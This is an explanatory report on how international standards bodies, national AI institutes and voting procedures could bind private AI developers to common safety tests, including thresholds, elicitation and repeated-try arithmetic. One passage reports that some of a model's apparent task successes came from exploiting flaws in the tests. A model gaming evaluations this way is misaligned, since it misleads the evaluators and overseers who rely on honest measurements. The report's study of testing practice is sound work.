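# Binding private AI developers to common safety testing through international technical standards

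## Standards, standards bodies and what it means to bind a company

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out, for repeated use, how to make, run or measure something. Shipping containers and Wi-Fi work across borders because firms in many countries follow the same standards. Since the late 2010s, international standards bodies have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence, and part of that work covers how to test whether a model is accurate, robust or dangerous. If every developer of advanced AI ran the same safety tests in the same way, governments, customers and competitors could compare the results. But a standards body in Geneva has no power to make a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou use its test methods. Companies usually follow standards because a legislature, a customer or an insurer gives them a reason to. The open question for AI is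 which of these outside pressures could lead private developers to accept common safety tests, and how far the influence of each would extend.

### The basic terms

The usual legal definition of a standard comes from the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty among WTO members. It defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods, "with which compliance is not mandatory". For example, British Standard BS 1363, which dates from 1947, fixes the size and spacing of the three pins on a household plug, requires a fuse, and limits how hot the plug may become under load. The standard alone does not oblige manufacturers to comply, but a factory that ignores it will make plugs that fit few British sockets.

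A technical regulation can have the same content as a standard, but compliance is compulsory. Since 1994, British safety regulations have essentially required ordinary plugs sold in shops to meet BS 1363, and sellers who ignore them risk prosecution. People blur the two terms in everyday speech. The "federal motor vehicle safety standards" that American carmakers must meet are technical regulations in the WTO's terms, and the standards bodies' own glossary, ISO/IEC Guide 2, allows a standard to be mandatory or voluntary. The WTO's narrower usage is more helpful here because it separates the document from whatever makes people obey it.

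Conformity assessment is any procedure for finding out whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. A laboratory technician does this by running a current through a sample plug and measuring the temperature, and an inspector does it by checking fuse holders on the production line. The manufacturer may do the work itself and declare the result. In certification, an independent body examines the plug and states in writing that it meets the requirements. Accreditation is an assessment of whether certifiers and laboratories are competent. In Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this, which gives a buyer who has never heard of a certifier some reason to trust its certificates.

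Many standards concern the organisation that makes the product. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects mistakes. A plug factory certified for quality management can still ship a badly designed plug. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for AI management, covers how a company governs its AI work but sets no limit on what a particular model may be able to do.

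### Who writes standards

Two of the main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are private associations under Swiss law. ISO (2021) describes itself in its statutes as not-for-profit and non-governmental, and admits one national body from each country. The American member is a private non-profit, while the Chinese member is a government agency. Under the statutes, approved international standards "constitute recommendations to the members", and each member is free to follow them or not. ISO can suspend a national body that fails to pay its dues, and its Council can expel one for cause. Companies are not members, so even these modest sanctions do not apply to them.

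ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, since 1987. In *Standards for AI Governance*, an Oxford technical report, Cihon (2019) estimated that the committee had produced about 3,000 standards, on subjects from programming languages to the JPEG image format. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI and has no legal existence of its own. National bodies appoint the experts who draft the subcommittee's standards, then vote on the drafts. Many of these experts work for technology companies, which are free to ignore the standards their own employees helped write.

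The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, and some of its instruments, such as the regulations on radio frequencies, are treaties. Its technical standards, however, are called "Recommendations" and are voluntary, like ISO's. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in the United States whose standards arm produced Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Countries do not have seats in it. Cihon noted that an engineer can join one of its AI working groups by contacting the group.

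In Europe, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, develop standards. Both are non-profit associations under Belgian law. EU legislation recognises them as official European standards bodies, which is why laws such as the EU AI Act can rely on their documents. They also place stricter obligations on their members than ISO does. When CEN adopts a European standard, each national member must adopt it too and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. This duty applies to the national standards bodies, and manufacturers don't have to follow the standard unless a law requires it.

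The United States divides standards work between a private organisation and a public one. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, holds the US seat in ISO. It approves the procedures of the many organisations that write American standards but writes none itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, calls itself the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards (NIST, 2026). It develops methods and guidelines but has no general power to regulate companies.

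### AI safety tests and the people who run them

A safety test of an AI model is a structured attempt to measure its dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. Testers may give the model a copy of a computer network and see whether it can break in, or ask it questions whose answers would help someone make a biological weapon. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, for instance by talking it out of a refusal. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training to bring out what the model can do. Two laboratories can test the same model for the same danger and reach different answers because one tried harder, a problem that does not arise when testing a product such as a plug.

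Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do most of this testing themselves. They also hire outside specialists. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on outside assessors that companies select. That description fits private testing, where the developer picks and pays the assessor, but "entirely" is too strong because governments also test models.

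Governments test AI through specialised institutes. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the institute's current name. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) CAISSI, part of NIST, helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. In June 2026, under its previous name, it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that these agreements allow it to test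 models before and after release.

Whether testing is voluntary matters most when the developer keeps its model on its own servers. CAISI needs no permission to examine a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. NIST lists evaluations of this kind on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2026. Testing a closed model before release requires the company's cooperation. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of new tests of hacking ability, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Companies could decline to take part, and the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported.

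CAISSI is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It then had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report there informally. The story compares AI testing with car testing. The US road safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set national rules, but no American agency yet does all of this for AI models.

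### Three senses of "bind"

A treaty would not close the gap by itself, because treaties bind states and reach others only indirectly. Under the WTO agreement, for example, central governments must observe the rules on technical regulations and take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them" to ensure that local authorities and non-governmental bodies in their territory comply. If the results are unsatisfactory and another country's trade suffers significantly, that country can bring a dispute, but only against the state. Ordinary manufacturers have no obligations under the agreement. A treaty on AI testing with the same design would oblige governments to impose tests on their developers, but developers would have no new duty until their government passed the necessary law.

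Treaties bind states rather than companies, and standards bodies do not bind anyone. A company comes under a real obligation or pressure only through law, contract or dependence.

Law binds a company when a court or regulator can order it to comply and penalise it for refusing. This is the strongest sense of "bind" because it does not depend on the company's consent, but courts and regulators tend to have less power to enforce their orders outside their own jurisdiction.

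Under a contract, the company has agreed to the duty, and the other party can sue or end the contract if the company breaches it. A supermarket chain might require BS 1363 certification in its purchase orders for plugs, and a government department might buy AI services only from firms that promise to run a given test. Such a duty can easily apply across borders, but it covers only those who signed, and they can renegotiate it. An agreement to let an institute test a model is binding in this sense only if the institute has some remedy when the company backs out.

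Dependence works without any enforceable promise. The company complies because it would otherwise lose something it needs, such as insurance cover, a large customer, access to a market or the confidence of investors. A plug maker will get a certificate that the law does not require if no wholesaler will stock its plugs without one. The pressure to comply depends on how badly the company needs what it would lose and whether it can get it elsewhere. A frontier developer whose models are in high demand may be harder to bind this way than a plug maker.

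The three kinds of binding often work together. British law can punish the shop or importer that sells an illegal plug, but it may not reach the factory overseas. The factory follows BS 1363 because its buyers' contracts require it and because it wants to sell in the British market. A public pledge on its own does not bind a company in any of the three senses. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration did not say how it would monitor the companies.

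### The early case for AI standards

Cihon made the best-known early argument that standards could govern AI even though they have no force of their own. He wrote that national rules alone might fragment, or lead countries to compete for AI companies by loosening regulation. International standards bodies already had experience bringing experts to agreement, and their standards had spread worldwide. Trade rules, national laws, government purchasing, and multinationals that demand compliance from suppliers could give the standards force. Shared standards might also build trust between rival laboratories, since a credible public commitment to a standard would reveal something about a laboratory's practices without exposing its research.

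He was careful about where this would work. Some standards need little enforcement because everyone gains by following them, such as those that let different makes of telephone call each other. Others, such as pollution rules, require a firm to bear a cost for the benefit of outsiders, so each firm is tempted to break them while hoping that the rest comply. Game theorists call the first situation a coordination game and model the second as a prisoner's dilemma. Safety tests are more like pollution rules, because the developer bears the expense and delay while much of the protection goes to other people.

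Cihon cited ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, as evidence that firms will sometimes pay for certification. In 2017 it had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. He conceded that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems. These figures show that a voluntary standard can be adopted very widely, but not that it changes what the most reluctant firms do.

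In 2019 Cihon expected market incentives to draw companies into writing product standards for AI. If one large market made a standard compulsory, multinationals might find it cheaper to comply everywhere, and would then lobby other governments to put the same burden on local competitors. But he thought a safety standard for basic research, which is far from any sale to a customer, was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers. Of the leading laboratories, only Google and Microsoft took part in the American committee that fed into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still described international work on AI standards as mainly about market efficiency and ethics, but it took that description from Cihon's report, so it is weak evidence of how much had changed since 2019.

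Cihon also warned that AI standards would become more political as governments saw commercial advantage in them, as had happened with 5G mobile networks. Judging by CAISI's official tasks, he was right. Besides testing, NIST assigns the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

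## How a testing standard is written

An ISO or IEC standard begins as a proposal, usually from one country's national body, and passes through a fixed series of drafts and votes set out in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. ISO, IEC and their joint committee JTC 1 each used to add their own variations, but the 2026 edition gives both organisations a single set of rules for the first time (ISO/IEC, 2026). It took effect on 5 October 2026, so it covers the AI testing documents that SC 42 is drafting now.

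### From proposal to publication

Before the formal process starts, a committee can list an idea as a preliminary work item while its supporters look for interest. The item lapses if it does not become a proposal within 24 months, according to ISO's guide to the new rules (2026).

The proposal describes the subject and explains why it needs a standard. The committee's participating members, or P-members, then vote on the proposal. P-members are national bodies that have agreed to vote and contribute; other countries can join as observers. The ballot normally lasts 12 weeks, though the new rules allow eight. A proposal has traditionally needed two-thirds of the votes cast and a promise from several countries (five in a committee as large as SC 42) to send experts. Without that promise, countries might vote for work they expect others to do.

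A working group then writes the working draft. Its members are supposed to contribute as individual experts, and countries do not vote at this stage. Once the group has a text it can defend, it sends national bodies a committee draft for comment. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists one such consultation, on certification schemes for AI, lasting ten weeks from 20 November 2025 to 29 January 2026. A draft may go round more than once. It moves on when the committee reaches consensus, which standards bodies define as no important interest keeping up its opposition on a substantial point, even if some members are still unhappy.

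The next stage is the enquiry draft, officially called a Draft International Standard. Every national body, including those outside the committee, normally has 12 weeks to vote on it. They may attach technical comments, which the working group uses to prepare a final draft. Members can only accept or reject that draft in the last ballot. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, the committee can skip the last ballot and go straight to publication.

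The usual ISO schedules for this process are 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford paper based on 50 interviews with standards experts. The new rules replace these schedules with a single limit of 36 months to reach approval. An International Standard can get one extension of up to a year, and ISO automatically cancels any project that misses its deadline.

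Until now, committee members have reviewed each published standard at regular intervals of no more than five years. From May 2027, every document will instead have a "stability date", and the committee will decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. ISO expects this to make reviews more flexible. A committee could in principle review a test method early if it is becoming outdated quickly, provided the committee still has experts willing to do the work.

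### Counting the votes

The enquiry draft and the final draft each have to pass two tests. JSA, the Japanese Standards Association, sets them out in a briefing for its members: at least two-thirds of the P-members that vote must be in favour, and negative votes must make up no more than a quarter of all the votes cast. Abstentions do not count. (Everyday committee decisions need only a simple majority of the P-members voting, in the earlier text of the Directives that Metanorma reproduces.)

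Suppose that 30 P-members vote and nobody else does, with 20 in favour and 10 against. The draft meets the two-thirds requirement exactly, but it fails because a third of the votes are negative and the limit is a quarter. With 30 votes cast, a draft can pass with at most seven negative votes.

Abstentions can change the result. If four of the ten opponents abstain, the count becomes 20 to 6, negative votes fall to 23%, and the same draft passes. A country that dislikes a draft therefore helps it pass by abstaining instead of voting against it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstained because they took less part in the work.

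Although the second test already requires 75% support, and ISO (2026) gives only that figure in its April bulletin, the two-thirds test matters when countries outside the committee also vote. If P-members split 19 to 11 and 20 other countries all vote in favour, only 22% of the votes are negative, but just 63% of the P-members support the draft, so it fails. The P-members, who do most of the work on a standard, can therefore block a draft that the other members support. Some AI testing documents come from a joint working group of two committees, in which case only the lead committee's P-members count towards the two-thirds.

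No country has a veto. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, have one vote each, so other countries could outvote them. But a safety test adopted over their objections would achieve little, because both would remain free to ignore it.

### Technical Specifications

A committee that cannot yet get agreement on a full standard, or whose subject is still changing, can publish a Technical Specification instead. This is faster because it skips the enquiry and the final ballot of the whole membership. Under the Directives before October 2026, a Technical Specification needed a two-thirds vote of the committee's own P-members, and the rule about a quarter of negative votes did not apply. The draft that failed with 20 votes for and 10 against would have passed as a Technical Specification.

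A Technical Specification is also weaker than an International Standard. It reflects agreement within one committee, while an International Standard has passed a vote open to every member. ISO has treated the specifications as provisional, with a review after three years to see whether they are ready to become standards. It has also allowed competing specifications on the same subject, provided that neither contradicts an International Standard. This is a real drawback for a test that every developer is supposed to run in the same way.

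### Singapore's project on generative AI

SC 42 has chosen this route for ISO/IEC 42119-8, its main project on testing generative AI, which will cover benchmarking and red teaming of systems that take text prompts and return text. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from a Singapore government agency, announced it in April as the first international standard of its kind, just before SC 42's plenary meeting in Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, a law firm's note, also calls it an "international standard" but gives the project's full designation, in which "TS" stands for Technical Specification. The note traces the project to testing tools that Singapore had already built for its own market.

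The project was at least ten months old when Singapore announced it. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* records that the proposal ballot closed (stage 10.60) on 10 June 2025. A year later, in June 2026, ISO still listed the project as newly registered (stage 20.00), which comes before the committee stage, although its page noted that a working group had prepared a draft. A sister project on red teaming for AI systems in general, also a Technical Specification, had reached the same stage by April 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. If 42119-8 takes the full 36 months from its proposal ballot, it will appear in mid-2028.

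BSI, the British national standards body, put the original proposal online for comment. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* explains that methods for assessing these systems are fragmented and that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants common ones. The proposers chose to leave out specific figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. This probably makes agreement easier and should help the document stay current for longer, but two laboratories could both follow it and put very different amounts of effort into testing.

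### Frontier projects outside SC 42

Singapore's project covers everything from shopping chatbots to code generators, while an American one covers only the most capable general-purpose models. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write INCITS 5942, a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, such as new cyber and biological threats. ANSI accredits INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, to write American standards. The framework will cover all of risk management, and the announcement does not promise a test method.

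The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, supports the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, said that the standard would help risk management keep pace with the technology. Cihon found few leading laboratories involved in this kind of work in 2019, so the Forum's involvement suggests that developers have become more interested. INCITS 5942 is a national project for now, but INCITS also prepares American positions for SC 42, which gives the text a possible path to an international vote. The new Directives replace the old fast track with a process for adopting existing documents, which might shorten that path.

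Britain is at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that AI progress had outpaced several risk-management practices and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It plans to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The plan followed a speech on 22 September in which the Prime Minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

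The institutes also write guidance together through an international network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, the EU and Singapore. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It can write guidance without a ballot of national standards bodies, but it dates from 2024, so it still took most of two years to produce its first document. China, which votes in SC 42, is not a member.

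### Are standards bodies too slow?

The clearest recent case of delay is the set of European standards meant to support the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the European Commission formally requested the standards in 2023. They cover high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not general-purpose models as such. By October 2025 several drafts were so late that the two organisations' technical boards adopted what CEN and CENELEC called an exceptional package of measures, hoping to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

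The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, there would be no final vote, and comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version of the standard. The published edition could therefore contain a mistake that a country had pointed out while supporting the draft.

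CEN and CENELEC replied to critics that the measure was temporary and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a fair defence of skipping the vote, since members can do little then except accept or reject the text, but a weaker one of postponing the comments, because outsiders have their best chance to change the text during the enquiry.

Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the standards were late largely because of a shortage of technical expertise, so the final vote was not the main cause. The risk management draft had attracted more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions, and the Commission had found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that its drafters were rewriting it, according to ETUC. That month the Commission also proposed that the Act's high-risk rules should apply only once the necessary standards and other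 support were in place, so late standards would delay those rules too.

Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards bodies would be badly suited to some questions even if they worked faster, including questions about values. Their case study was fairness in large language models, where countries have different laws and no formula settles what is fair. One interviewee said that a system built to an American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Standards committees expect technical arguments, and several interviewees doubted that they could handle a moral disagreement.

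Roberts and Ziosi call the other group "leading-edge" questions. Experts have not yet settled on a method for these, so consensus procedures work poorly. Roberts and Ziosi say the traditional bodies will not be able to specify cutting-edge methods of model testing and evaluation in enough detail. They would have ISO and IEC write higher-level standards on well-established problems, build stronger relationships with AI institutes and industry consortia, and rely on these groups informally for detailed test specifications. They are wary of faster procedures, which could weaken scrutiny and still be slower than a consortium.

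Safety testing may still need ISO, even though ISO lost to the more agile Internet Engineering Task Force when it tried to standardise the internet. Companies had to agree on internet standards for their equipment to connect, but they have no such incentive to adopt a common safety test. Roberts and Ziosi think the links that traditional standards bodies like ISO have with governments and certifiers still give companies a reason to follow their standards.

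The paper's evidence is mostly about fairness, and the paper does not present its case as representative. Dangerous-capability tests may be easier in one respect, since few governments would dispute that a model should not help a stranger make a biological weapon. Deciding how much help is too much still requires a judgement about acceptable risk. The leading-edge objection also applies fully, because testers are still working out how to elicit what a model can do. Singapore's decision to leave figures out of ISO/IEC 42119-8 fits the paper's advice, but somebody else will then have to supply them.

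### Who does the writing

Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. The organisers expected more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies at SC 42's April 2026 meeting. In Europe, around 200 people from 22 countries registered for JTC 21's plenary in November 2025. According to the trade unions' newsletter, they included representatives of consumer, union and small-business groups and a few non-profits.

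These figures count countries and people, not employers. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes or drafts standards, so their evidence of company influence comes from interviews. Several interviewees said that established technology companies had significant influence. One contrasted company-funded experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Some described how a multinational can place experts in several national committees. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, so the company could influence several votes.

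Technical consortia have interests too. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, and two earlier parts of the series cite its benchmarks as examples. When it invited others to join, it quoted the saying that "standards are made by those in the room." Its knowledge is useful to the committee, and it also stands to gain if more people adopt its tests.

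Governments cite the international standards they lead as a sign of influence. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua, described a risk guide for generative AI as the first international standard proposal on governing the technology and said China was leading it. A headline linked to the story credited China with leading 78 international AI standards. Such totals show who took the initiative, but not how much of the leader's text survived the votes.

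Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for a working group's agendas and minutes. In August 2025 the Commission answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations. The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that European standards of this kind form part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It also wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

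In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on how they were involving small firms and civil society. But the Commission described standardisation as a private activity and said it could not interfere in a draft's technical content if the draft met the legal requirements. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged the efforts at inclusiveness but wrote that important issues remained, particularly transparency. The Ombudsman, who can recommend changes but not order them, asked for a meeting by mid-June on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

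JTC 21 has made some effort to widen participation. It has a task group on inclusiveness, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the group's co-chairs that year came from the trade union confederation itself and from ANEC, a consumer organisation. The task group has surveyed participants about their interests, experience and available time. The French national body is using EU money to prepare training for newcomers. In the United States, NIST has experimented with "zero drafts", early texts that people can comment on without joining a committee.

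The unions themselves doubt how much this achieves. In a presentation at a CEN and CENELEC (2026) seminar in January, they complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. The two bodies give groups like theirs a "right of opinion", which the unions called "nice to have" but of limited power. The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC hold the votes, and the unions do not have enough experts to assign one to lobby each member.

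Adding civil society experts would still leave a gap in participation by AI developers. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standards work because they had no tradition of it and little incentive to learn. Established technology firms may therefore have too much influence over tests meant partly for these absent companies. The American frontier project could narrow that gap if developers send their own testers to work on it.

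Wider participation also takes time. Some interviewees described newcomers who had missed earlier meetings and then reopened points on which a committee had nearly agreed. Europe's small drafting group avoids this by using only people who are already active, most of whom have employers that can pay for their hours.

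## What a common safety test has to specify

A standard for AI can contain process requirements, which cover how a company organises its work; test methods, which cover how to run and score a test; and thresholds, which set the result at which a model fails. All three have to exist if every developer is to run the same test and stop at the same level of danger. So far, standards bodies have finished some process requirements and some general test methods.

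The best-known process standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management. Another, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on applying to AI the general approach to risk management in ISO 31000. A developer could follow both carefully without running any particular test on any particular model.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers test methods for AI systems. Part 2 covers testing techniques over the life of a system. Part 3 covers ways to check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, including simulation and formal mathematical methods. Both have reached the publication stage, according to MLCommons. The parts closest to safety testing, Parts 7 and 8, are still drafts. Part 7 covers red teaming, and EnterpriseSG presented Part 8 as a way to make test results for generative AI reproducible and comparable.

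No international standard sets a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must hold back a frontier model. Lawmakers have largely left that decision to the companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, quotes the main provisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but neither it nor the EU code sets the threshold itself.

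### Why thresholds are the hardest part

Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk to accept. BS 1363 can limit how hot a plug may become because engineers know what heat does to plastic and wiring. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, a rate engineers can estimate from component tests and decades of records. Nobody has a comparable record for biological attacks planned with AI, so testers cannot convert a score on a biology test into a probability of deaths. Even if they could, governments would have to decide whether the model's benefits justified that risk, much of which would fall on people who never use the model.

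*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (October 2025), contrasts the aviation figure with company safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they look for and how they will respond. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety in standards.

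The ISO documents are stricter than the company frameworks about the reasoning behind risk criteria. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 has to consider how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences when it sets its criteria. The company frameworks mostly describe a catastrophe in words and rarely explain the choice of threshold. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether a company's tiers for different dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, represent equal risks.

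The developers' frameworks are more concrete about testing than the ISO documents. Anthropic and Microsoft start with a quick check and run deeper tests if the results are worrying, a step missing from Guide 51. Some frameworks also provide for reporting serious incidents, which none of the three ISO documents explicitly covers, and for outside testing, which risk standards rarely mention. ISO uses "risk evaluation" to mean comparing a risk with the organisation's criteria, while developers use "evaluation" to mean the test itself, so a company can complete one kind of evaluation without doing the other.

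Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. A developer would then have to justify its threshold and connect it to severity and likelihood, but two developers could still justify different thresholds.

Developers' capability thresholds already differ. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and nine of these included capability thresholds, according to METR's comparison. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and similar weapons was significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, referred to someone with only introductory experience of biology. OpenAI measured the help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a baseline without generative AI. A laboratory checking these thresholds by experiment would have to recruit different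 volunteers and give the comparison groups different tools, so it could easily reach different verdicts on the same model.

### What two laboratories have to agree on

If laboratories in London and Singapore test a model for the same danger, their results are comparable only if they agree on which version to test, what tools it can use, which elicitation methods to use, how many attempts to allow, how to score them, how to handle uncertainty and what to report.

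A common safety test has to specify the version of the model as well as its name, because cloud providers may run the same model with its weights stored at lower precision, or limit how much text it can take in, and either change can alter its scores. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes, completed a best-practice document on such testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to record the version, the provider, the exact test code and whether the developer's safeguards were on.

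A model uses tools through a harness, the software that connects it to them, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness preserved the important parts of earlier work as the session grew longer. A laboratory with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model. In similar exercises at Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

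A laboratory that elicits every model's abilities with identical prompts can compare the models directly, but some will do worse because the prompts suit them badly. Tuning the prompts to each model gives a better measure of what it can do, at some loss of comparability. The network recommends identical scoring in both cases and choosing between them based on the purpose of the test. Tuning makes more sense for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker would also look for prompts that work. But testers who tune their prompts on the same questions they report results for will overstate the model's ability. The network's rule of thumb is to tune on 70–80% of the questions and keep the other 20–30% unseen until the final run.

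Scoring is harder when models find shortcuts. METR's initial results suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and that the estimate fell to about six hours without them. Two laboratories with different rules on shortcuts could publish figures for the same model that differ by a factor of two.

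In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (June 2026), OpenAI proposed a short list of what assessors should disclose: which system they tested, its tool access and harness, how they elicited its capabilities, what resources they allowed and how they checked the results. The company's May playbook has a fuller list that also includes the claim under test, the content of the tasks and a detailed budget, including retries and cost. Neither list includes a margin of error, which the network recommends reporting.

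OpenAI has a stake in how tests are specified. It would let testers withhold details for security or confidentiality, and it offers its own Codex software as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, though rivals may not accept it. Still, OpenAI now says it participates in SC 42, whereas Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had described it as largely absent from formal standards work.

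The network's guidance is also limited to tests that a computer can score automatically, mostly sets of questions. It excludes red teaming, tests of agents that act over many steps, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, which are often the tests that matter most for frontier safety. Much of the advice still applies to agents, however.

### How many tries

Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2% of single tries. If *p* is the chance of success on one try and *k* is the number of independent tries, the chance of at least one success is:

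1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A threshold is incomplete without a value for *k*, the number of tries allowed. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each try (*p* = 0.02), its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, in ten tries and 87% in a hundred. If a standard fails any model whose chance of success is above 50%, this model will pass at a laboratory that allows 34 tries (49.7%) and fail at one that allows 35 (50.7%).

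The right value of *k* depends on the threat. Someone attacking a server can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again with little effort, so a large *k* is realistic. Someone following a faulty recipe in a biology laboratory might lose weeks before noticing. OpenAI suggests that testers also report the expected cost per success where they can measure it. At a 2% success rate, a success takes 50 tries on average, so at $4 per try it costs about $200.

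The formula assumes that the model has the same 2% chance of solving every task. A model that always solves two tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 98 also averages 2%, but extra tries would not help it. To tell these cases apart, laboratories have to report results task by task. They also need to be careful when they see no successes, because the model in the example still has a 13% chance of failing all of 100 tries. With no successes in 100 tries, a laboratory can rule out only success rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

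### The joint testing exercises

Members of the international network have run three joint exercises to find out how much such choices matter. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, described the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

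| Institute | GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

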